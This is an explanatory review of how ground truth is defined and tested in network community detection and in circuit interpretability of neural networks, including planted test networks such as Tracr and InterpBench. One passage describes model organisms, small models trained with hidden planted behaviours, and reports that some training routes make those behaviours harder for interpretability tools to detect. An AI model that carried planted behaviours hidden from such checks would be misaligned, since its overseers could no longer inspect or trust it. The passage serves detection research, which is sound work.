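Network scientists often test methods on real graphs by using known facts about the nodes as the answer key, such as the party that each politician belongs to. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, argue against this practice. Labels describe the nodes, whereas modules describe how the nodes connect. If a method's groups don't match the labels, there are four possible reasons:

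- The labels have nothing to do with the edges.
- The labels and the groups reflect different patterns in the edges.
- The graph has no modules, or they are too weak to detect.
- The method failed.

Most researchers assume the last. The same problem arises in a neural network if the labels are functions that human analysts assigned to its neurons.

A common test graph shows the friendships among 34 members of a karate club that later split in two. Researchers usually treat the two factions as the correct answer. Peel and colleagues show that a plain SBM with two groups fits the graph better when it separates leaders, who have many ties, from followers, who have few. A degree-corrected SBM, which allows for differences in the number of ties, gives groups closer to the factions. The degree-corrected model would therefore score better against the factions, but the plain one might score better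 against a list of the club's four officers.

They also propose a way to check whether labels are relevant. It groups the nodes by label, fits a block model to those groups, and calculates how many bits it takes to describe the graph, then repeats this with shuffled labels. In a friendship network of 71 lawyers, grouping by rank or by office took fewer bits than almost any shuffle ($p < 10^{-6}$ for each), but grouping by law school did not ($p = 0.13$). Since rank and office are both relevant, neither can be the only correct division.

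A researcher could run this test on a neural network by labelling each unit with its function, then shuffling the labels within each layer. A positive result would show that function is related to the weights, but other divisions might fit equally well.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Peel and colleagues also prove that a graph's edges alone never determine which partition produced it. Any graph could have come from a random-graph model with a single group, or from a model that puts each node in its own group and specifies every edge. These two explanations are trivial, but some graphs, such as the karate club network, have two interesting ones.

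Their second result is a no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over all possible problems, every method has the same accuracy. A "problem" here is a rule that gives the probability that each partition of a graph is the right one. The theorem gives all rules equal weight, which makes every partition equally likely for every graph. The edges then contain no evidence about which partition is right, so no method can do better than guessing.

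The theorem defines accuracy as adjusted mutual information (AMI), because ordinary NMI gives higher scores to divisions into many small groups, regardless of the graph. AMI still gives a slight advantage to two extreme answers, putting all nodes in one group or each node in its own group. This advantage shrinks extremely fast as graphs grow and is already below 0.00001 with ten nodes.

The theorem is a weak objection to a method intended for one kind of network, because trained networks are not an even sample of all conceivable problems. Peel and colleagues note that one method can be best within a restricted class of problems. This is another reason to run planted tests with a generator whose graphs resemble the networks of interest.

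### Two planted answers in one graph

Even a synthetic graph can have more than one correct partition. *Generative models for two-ground-truth partitions in networks* (Mangold and Roth, 2023) introduces the stochastic cross-block model, which plants two partitions in the same graph. In the paper's experiments, one partition divides the nodes into two ordinary modules, and the other divides them into a well-connected core and a sparse periphery. Each module contains half of the core and half of the periphery, so the two partitions together split the nodes into four equal groups.

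Suppose that two nodes should connect with probability $\theta_1$ according to the first partition and $\theta_2$ according to the second. If $\rho$ is the density of the whole graph, the generator connects them with probability

$$\frac{\theta_1\theta_2}{\rho}.$$

For a graph of 400 nodes with a mean degree of 10, $\rho$ is 2.5%. Let $\theta_1$ be 4% within modules and 1% between them. Let $\theta_2$ be 4% within the core, 2.5% between core and periphery, and 1% within the periphery. The edge probabilities are then:

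| Pair of nodes | Same module | Different modules |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the core | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| One in the core, one in the periphery | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Both in the periphery | 1.6% | 0.4% |

Averaging over core and periphery recovers 4% and 1% for the modules, and averaging over the modules recovers 4%, 2.5% and 1% for the core and periphery. Both partitions therefore describe the graph correctly.

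Mangold and Roth varied the strength of both structures, fitted a plain and a degree-corrected SBM to each graph, and drew 50 partitions from each fitted model. When both structures were strong, the models mostly found the four crossed groups. When one was weak, they found the other. Both planted partitions appeared among the draws only in a very small range of settings, even though a partition counted as recovered if it placed 75% of the nodes correctly, and guessing would place 50%. Whether a different method could find both more often is an open question.

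A method that finds the four crossed groups has hardly made a mistake, because merging them in one way gives the modules and merging them in another gives the core and periphery. But the four groups have an ARI of only 0.50 with either planted partition. A method that recovered the core and periphery perfectly would have an ARI of about 0 with the modules, so a researcher who planted both structures but scored only the modules would conclude that the method had failed completely. The layers and modules in the worked test competed in a similar way.

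### Many circuits for one behaviour

The best evidence on whether a trained network has a single correct decomposition comes from circuits, although a circuit is not a partition because it selects some parts of a network and ignores the rest. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check nearly every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

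They first ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. The circuits averaged about 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total. When they instead started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network could implement them, they found 159 mappings that passed every intervention test, including at least one for each algorithm.

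The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five units. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for larger tasks. XOR has only four possible inputs, so many descriptions can fit it, and many of the circuits may differ only by a unit or two. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

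In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in the language model GPT-2, on the task of identifying who receives something in a sentence. After finding one circuit, they searched for a second, with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and both gave the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

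Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit over 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that there is no common core. However, 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly share no edges, and the 11 shared edges alone gave over 90% accuracy. Removing three particular edges together from the full model lowered its accuracy from 100% to 31%. But removing any one of them had almost no effect, and for each of two sentence patterns taken separately, the researchers found working circuits that used none of the three.

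Some of the disagreement between circuits also comes from how little of the model's output they have to reproduce. With another search method, the two least similar circuits shared 6% of their edges when they only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

Circuits with different edges may also be versions of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, using words of different frequency. The circuits for rare and common words had different edges, but each worked about equally well on the other's words. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared across most frequency bands gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small models trained to follow two separate rules. The edges for rare and common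 words probably differ because information can take several redundant routes, and the search keeps one more or less arbitrarily.

### How extraction changes the answer

How much two circuits overlap can depend on what counts as a node. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits for different tasks in the Gemma-2 models shared 62–100% of their components under one method. When the nodes were neurons, the overlap was at most 19%, except for one pair of closely related tasks. So the same models could seem to use one general mechanism or many separate ones.

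Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show that the rule for breaking ties can greatly change how similar two circuits appear. They trained transformers to predict the next step of simple proofs, then compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. For each model, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit. The overlap between the lists, measured as shared heads divided by all heads on either list, was 0.666. But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by taking the heads in numerical order. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.028.

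The high figure therefore came mostly from the numbering. The low figure is unsurprising, because heads with the same number in separately trained models can have different functions. A second measure, based on groups of connections, gave an overlap of 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random baseline.

Graphs of features can be unstable for a different reason. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied autoencoders that keep only the highest-scoring of thousands of features, for example 16 out of 32,768. Researchers can use an attribution graph to estimate how switching off a feature in one layer affects features in the next. The usual graph is calculated as if the next layer still kept the same features, but in five pairs of public autoencoders, switching off one feature changed which ones it kept in 74–89% of cases.

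Li therefore added the predicted changes to all the scores and selected the top features again. In one pair, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change gives 1. The problem comes largely from the selection rule. With an autoencoder that keeps every feature with a positive score, the usual graph had an error of only 0.075.

The cut-off also makes graphs from different training runs look less alike. Li trained autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points and used the features of one to reconstruct the graph of another. The reconstruction captured 85% of the graph with all features, but 47% with only the selected ones. Adding back the 10% of unselected features closest to the cut-off recovered about three quarters of the difference. Modules found in such a graph could therefore gain or lose members because of tiny differences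 in score.

### What this means for scores and repeated runs

If a network has several good divisions, scoring a method against only one of them penalizes correct answers. On a cross-block graph, the researcher should score the method against three answer keys, which are the two planted partitions and the four groups formed by crossing them, and report the best result. More keys make a high score by luck more likely, so the researcher should compare the result with the best score that random partitions achieve on the same keys. This is feasible with three keys, but nobody could list every valid division of a large trained network.

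When the correct division is unknown, agreement between runs can't show that a method has found it. A method that always returns the core and periphery gives the same result on every run, even though the modules are an equally good answer. Agreement can also be high by chance. When Sheng and Fu repeatedly extracted circuits from the same model, the overlap was 0.78–0.80, but for the model with 75% of its weights at zero, random selections of the same size gave 0.75–0.77. Disagreement doesn't prove error either, because each run may have found a different valid answer.

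### Judging a division by its purpose

One reply is that a useful division doesn't have to be uniquely correct. Peel and colleagues note that the best way to cluster data depends on what the clusters are for. In the karate club, dividing members by faction better predicts which new club each will join, while dividing them into leaders and followers better predicts whose departure would break the most ties.

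One natural purpose of dividing a neural network into modules is to predict the effect of an intervention. If a group of units is a module for one task, removing it should hurt performance on that task but not on others. Sheng and Fu tested such a prediction on proofs that combine several rules. They removed the parts of each combined-task circuit that did not appear in the circuits for the single rules. In the model with 75% of its weights at zero, accuracy on five combined tasks fell from 97.5–100% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the single rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. The removed parts matter for combining rules, though much more for some tasks than for others.

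The purpose has to be specific, because a graph can be good for one prediction and bad for another. Li's corrected graph predicted the next layer's features much better. But when he used those predictions to estimate how the model's choice between a singular and a plural verb would change, the average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for predicting no change at all. This was a single task in a small model, but it shows that a better description of the features doesn't always give better predictions of behaviour.

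Critics also doubt that a successful intervention reveals the mechanism. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over this. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that an intervention can activate normally dormant pathways, and so give a false picture of how the network works. Wu and colleagues replied that the explanation was still useful if it let researchers predict and control the network. Both can be right, because controlling a behaviour is a different aim from explaining how it normally arises.

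Several divisions may pass the same intervention test, and then there is no reason to call only one of them correct for that purpose. A researcher who needs to choose between them can look for an intervention on which their predictions differ and run it.

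## Test networks whose planted parts compute something

Planted graphs have known modules but don't compute anything, while the modules in trained networks are unknown. Several teams have therefore studied or built systems that perform a task through a known internal computation.

### Neuroscience methods on a known chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, in an Atari games console. Engineers know what every part of this chip does, from single transistors to the units that store numbers and do arithmetic. Jonas and Kording simulated its 3,510 transistors while it started up three games, so they had complete data and could intervene anywhere.

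They removed transistors one at a time. In 1,565 cases this had no effect, and in 1,560 it stopped all three games. The other transistors were necessary for only some of the games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, so one that is needed only for Donkey Kong is not specialized for that game. Likewise, a group of units in a neural network whose removal affects results only for pictures of trucks may carry out a general step that only the truck pictures in the test required.

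The experiment closest to a module search grouped the transistors in one region of the chip by their wiring. Some groups made sense, such as one containing the transistors that retain digital values and another controlling three of the chip's registers, which store numbers. But the groups did not show how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction.

Methods based on activity also found real signals. One method split the activity of all the transistors into six components, some of which followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Another estimated which regions influence each other. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

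This study is more of a warning than a measurement, because Jonas and Kording compared the results with an engineer's understanding of the chip, not with a numerical ground truth. Starting a game also uses many functions at once, and they note that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position in the text separately, as an MLP layer does, while others combine values from several positions, as an attention head does.

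One of their programs calculates what share of the tokens so far are "x". It first marks each "x" with a 1 and then averages the marks up to each position:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph, with one node for each operation.
2. List the values that each operation can produce. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the length of the text are limited.
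3. Translate each operation into an MLP or an attention head.
4. Assign these parts to layers, so that each one runs after the parts it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The residual stream of the compiled example has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the share. Researchers can therefore compare a method's output with a complete description of the network.

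However, compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no features share dimensions. A module search on such a network would be unrealistically easy because most units have no edges.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by training them to use a smaller residual stream. The example needed only six dimensions to work as well as before. When they compressed a network that sorts numbers, it still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers no longer matched the original ones (the average cosine similarity was about 0.8). It seemed to store each number's target position as a single quantity, whereas the compiled network used a separate dimension for each possible position. The compiled network's known structure was therefore a partly wrong description of the compressed one. They recommend treating tests on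 compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

### Training a network to follow a circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 transformers, each trained to implement a known circuit. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a Tracr program. The other implements a simplified version of the published circuit for identifying the indirect object in a sentence.

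The researchers assign each part of the circuit to a component of the new network, such as an attention head. They train the network with interchange interventions. In each one, they run the network on a base input but replace one component's activation with its value on another input, the source. The network should then give the same output as the original circuit does after the same replacement.

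In the example above, suppose the base is "x a c x" and the source is "a x x a". The base output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. If the researchers replace the component that marks each "x", the marks become 0, 1, 1, 0, so the output should become 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2.

This form of training, which other researchers had introduced earlier, never intervenes on components outside the planned circuit. Those components can therefore take over part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues found that this happened in practice, and they added a term to the training objective to prevent it:

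$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{output on } b \text{ with } V \text{ taken from } s\big).$$

Here $b$ is the base input, $s$ is the source, $y_b$ is the correct output for the base, and $V$ is a component outside the circuit. In the example, replacing such a component should leave the output at 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Training continued until the networks passed both kinds of test on every validation example, which usually took one to eight hours on one graphics processor.

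The resulting networks' weight distributions are much closer than Tracr's to those of ordinary trained networks. But the answer key is less certain than Tracr's, because it depends on the kind of intervention used in training. Gupta and colleagues found that only components in the circuit mattered when they replaced activations with their averages, but that other components also mattered when they replaced activations with zeros. They acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, although many researchers consider replacement with zeros unreliable.

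They used 16 of the networks to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests each edge by intervening on it, did better than subnetwork probing, which learns what to keep by gradient descent ($p \approx 0.0004$). An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, had not clearly shown which of the two was better. Edge attribution patching, a simple gradient-based method, did poorly, but a refined version was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

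Each network performs only one task, which is the main limitation for testing module searches. The answer key shows which components belong to the circuit, but there is no set of modules to recover. Gupta and colleagues suggest training one network to implement many circuits. Until someone does this, the networks that Watanabe and colleagues trained on data from three source networks are a closer test of whether a method can separate modules.

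### Using known circuits to test scores and explanations

Known circuits can also show whether a score is reliable. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) examines one such score, faithfulness, which it calculates from output probabilities while replacing the signals from everything outside the circuit. The study uses ten InterpBench tasks and four published circuits from language models. It swaps some of each circuit's components for others from outside the circuit to make many alternatives of the same size, then measures how often each alternative gives the same answer as the whole model on new examples.

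A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness score agrees with the model less often. When the replacement signals came from other inputs, the score misranked 0.7–16.3% of pairs of altered circuits on the InterpBench tasks and 4.4–7.8% on the published circuits. The score was much less reliable when zeros replaced the signals. In pairs that included the planted circuit, it misranked up to 77.2% on one task, compared with at most 9.3% on any task when the signals came from other inputs.

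Some of the failures with zeros may occur because InterpBench never trains its networks to withstand that kind of replacement. But the problem also occurred in an ordinary language model, where replacing signals with zeros led to the wrong choice in 55.6% of pairs that included the published circuit for comparing years.

The study suggests that the replacement signals put the circuit in unfamiliar conditions, and that its score partly depends on how well it works in them. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 selected errors. The same concern applies to module searches, because removing everything outside a module also changes the signals that reach it. The planted circuits serve mainly as starting points here, since the study compares circuits by their behaviour, not by how closely they match the answer key.

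*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of circuits instead of searches for them. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, describes the roles of 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits. An agent built on a language model receives a circuit and has to work out what each component does. Agents using four different language models chose the right one of five role labels for 67–79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label. Their written descriptions scored between 0.25 and 0.59 out of 1, so choosing the right label did not always mean understanding the component. The circuits have only two components on average, which makes them much simpler than any realistic module.

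### Checking a module graph against a known function

Another approach is to choose a function with known intermediate steps and train a network on examples of it. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (October 2026) does this with functions made of small parts, such as one that combines eight inputs in pairs and then combines the results. Its networks, called LeWi, also learn where to place their connections.

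Each neuron has a position in a three-dimensional space. Two neurons in neighbouring layers connect only if the score

$$s_{ij} = R^2 - \lVert \mathbf{e}_i - \mathbf{e}_j \rVert^2$$

is positive, where $\mathbf{e}_i$ and $\mathbf{e}_j$ are their positions and $R^2$ is 1.5. At a distance of 1, the score is 0.5 and the network multiplies the connection's weight by about 0.62. At a distance of 1.3, there is no connection. Training moves neurons closer together if a stronger connection would reduce the error, and further apart if a weaker one would.

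After training, the researchers match each group of nearby neurons to an intermediate step of the function by testing how well the group's activity predicts that step's value. They can then count the correct edges between groups. Precision is the share of the edges found that are in the target graph, and recall is the share of the target's edges that were found. If a target has 15 edges and a method finds 10, of which 8 are correct, the precision is 0.80 and the recall is 0.53. The $F_1$ score, which combines the two, is 0.64.

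The average $F_1$ on four kinds of structured function was more than three times that of untrained and randomized networks. The average was 0.473 for edges that start at an intermediate step. Precision was higher than recall for every kind of function, so missing edges were more common than false ones. This test scores the dependencies between modules, which comparing partitions does not measure.

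The answer key has two weaknesses, however. The researchers use the target's values to match groups to steps, so the score measures agreement with a known structure and doesn't test whether the method can discover an unknown one. The key also describes the function rather than the network. Because different computation graphs can produce the same function, a low score could mean either that the method failed or that the network computes the answer another way.

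Fixing the wiring doesn't seem to remove this uncertainty. In a further experiment, the researchers trained reference networks whose connections matched the target graph from the start. They replaced the activity that best represented each intermediate step and compared the new output with what the target function would give. Even at the best layer for each step, the network's new output explained only 48–77% of the variation in the target's. Some of the shortfall may come from imperfect training or an imperfect search for the right activity, but a planted structure doesn't guarantee that the network computes each step where the researcher expects.

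The extraction method also needs the neurons' positions, which ordinary networks don't have. So the study shows how to score a module graph but doesn't test a method that could be used on an existing network.

### Toy models of superposition

Small networks can also test methods that look for the parts from which modules are made. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, present an earlier version of the method that splits weight matrices into subcomponents. One of their test networks stores five features in two dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them:

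$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Each of the five columns of $W$ holds the direction for one feature. A column matters only when its feature is present, so the correct decomposition has one subcomponent per column. The method could use up to 20 subcomponents, but it used five and left the other 15 close to zero. The five matched the columns in direction, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000, and their lengths were within 1%. An older method found subcomponents that were about 10% too short.

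The correct answer was less clear for another toy network, which has 50 neurons and approximates 100 functions, so several neurons contribute to each function. The researchers were initially unsure whether its output matrix contained 100 mechanisms or only one. The older method had found 100, and its developers had accepted this result. The new method found one, which uses the whole matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues give good reasons to prefer the new result, including that it matches the original network's computation more closely. But the answer came partly from the method being tested, so this case is weaker evidence than the five-feature network.

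These tests also leave out grouping subcomponents into larger mechanisms, the step closest to a module search. The groups in the toy models were obvious, so the researchers didn't need an algorithm to find them.

### Handcrafted networks and their trained counterparts

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) compares networks with handwritten weights to trained networks of the same size. The task is to decide which quarter of the plane a point lies in. In one handcrafted network, four neurons detect whether each coordinate is positive or negative, and later neurons combine their outputs to determine the quarter.

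Bleher's method gradually suppresses a group of neurons, using only activity patterns that real inputs could produce, and records which other neurons change. It builds a structure that contains both single links and larger groups of linked neurons. In the handcrafted network, the first links to appear joined the neuron for a quarter to the two detectors it depends on, as intended. Because the network's computation was known, it was also clear that the method had failed to record that these two detectors act together. It missed this because it tests a joint effect only if it has already found a link between the neurons involved.

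The structures for the trained networks were much larger, with up to 365 parts compared with at most 23 in the handcrafted ones. But random networks gave structures of similar size, so the larger size is not good evidence that training produces complicated cooperation between neurons. In one of the two designs, five of the 12 structures from untrained networks were larger than the trained network's structure for the same quarter. A method can therefore describe a handcrafted network well and still produce results on a trained one that have little to do with learning.

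### Making learned circuits easier to read

Researchers can also let training determine the computation, while keeping it simple enough to check afterwards. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues) describes language models that OpenAI trained on Python code with most weights held at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers removed as many nodes as they could without stopping the model from performing a given task. At equal performance, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

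One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine edges, determines whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, another records which mark opened it, and an attention head copies this information to the end. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over the text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists because the average would become too small.

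A pruning method found these circuits and people interpreted them, so they are strong hypotheses rather than planted modules that are known to be correct. They are still useful for checking what a graph method would find. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 edges in total, but the circuit uses only nine of them. The other 78% serve some other purpose or none. A method that looks for groups whose edges are mostly internal could easily miss this circuit, even though its function is unusually clear. The weak modules that Filan and colleagues found in ordinary networks may therefore be little evidence of whether those networks contain distinct circuits.

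These models are also extremely inefficient to train and run. The researchers have begun to link sparse models to ordinary ones by training a mapping between their activations, but the results are preliminary.

### Planted computation may differ from learned computation

A method can do well on these networks because planted computation is easier to find than learned computation. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested a similar concern about model organisms, which are language models that researchers train to show a particular behaviour in order to check whether interpretability methods can uncover it.

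The team trained each of 61 small models to show one of three harmless behaviours. Some treated false claims about baking cakes as true, some favoured Italian food, and some mentioned submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. The team used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Most methods trained the behaviour into an otherwise finished model, but the most realistic one changed some of the data in a normal stage of the model's training.

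They then tried several interpretability methods, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. How well these methods found the behaviour depended strongly on how it had been trained in. The ranking of training methods from easiest to hardest to detect varied with the behaviour, the base model and the interpretability method. Behaviours trained in with the realistic training were often among the hardest to find.

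Distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing model's answers, also made the behaviour harder to find. Activation oracles identified it 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in models distilled from them. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each interpretability method on models made in many ways.

These models contain planted behaviours, not planted circuits or modules, so the percentages don't apply to InterpBench. But all of InterpBench's networks come from essentially one training procedure, which may favour some methods. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to pass every test perfectly. This could explain why some gradient-based methods did poorly, so the ranking of methods might differ on ordinary networks.

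It also weakens the argument that a method that fails on these small networks will certainly fail on large ones. A failure is a good reason to doubt the method, but the researcher should first check whether it comes from an unusual property of the test network. The simplest check is to plant the same circuit with several training procedures and see whether the method fails on all of them.

### Planting a change during training

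None of these tests includes a known history of modules that merge, split or vanish. A compiled network has no training history, and InterpBench checks its circuits only at the end of training. Researchers could save checkpoints of any network they train, but they would not know when each part should appear.

Interchange training could provide such a history. A researcher could train a network to place two steps of a computation in separate attention heads, then change the assignment and continue training until both steps were in the same head. Interchange tests would confirm the planted assignment before and after the merger. During the transition, neither assignment would fully describe the network, so the researcher would have to score those checkpoints separately, as with merging modules in an evolving block model. Such a network would match the original problem much more closely than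 a sequence of graphs would, but each history would require its own training run.

The table compares planted graphs with the main kinds of test network.

| | Planted graphs | Compiled or handcrafted networks | InterpBench | Networks trained on a known function | Weight-sparse transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | Exact partition | Exact computation, unless later training changes it | One circuit per network, confirmed by interventions | Known for the function, less certain for the network | No planted answer; pruning finds the circuits |
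| Function | None | Known for every part | Known for each part of the circuit | Known for the function's intermediate steps | Interpreted by hand for a few circuits |
| Realism | Can imitate a network's wiring, but not its computation | Low | Realistic weights, but tiny networks with one task | Learned weights, but artificial tasks | Real code, but unusual weights |
| Cost | Very low | Low | About 1–8 hours of training per network | Low to moderate, depending on the number of runs | High |
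| Control of difficulty | Precise, through edge densities and module sizes | Through the choice of program and the amount of compression | Through the choice of circuit and network size | Through the function, the number of examples and irrelevant inputs | Through the share of weights held at zero |
| Change over time | Any scripted history | None | Possible in principle, but not yet planted | Checkpoints possible, but no known history | Checkpoints possible, but no known history |
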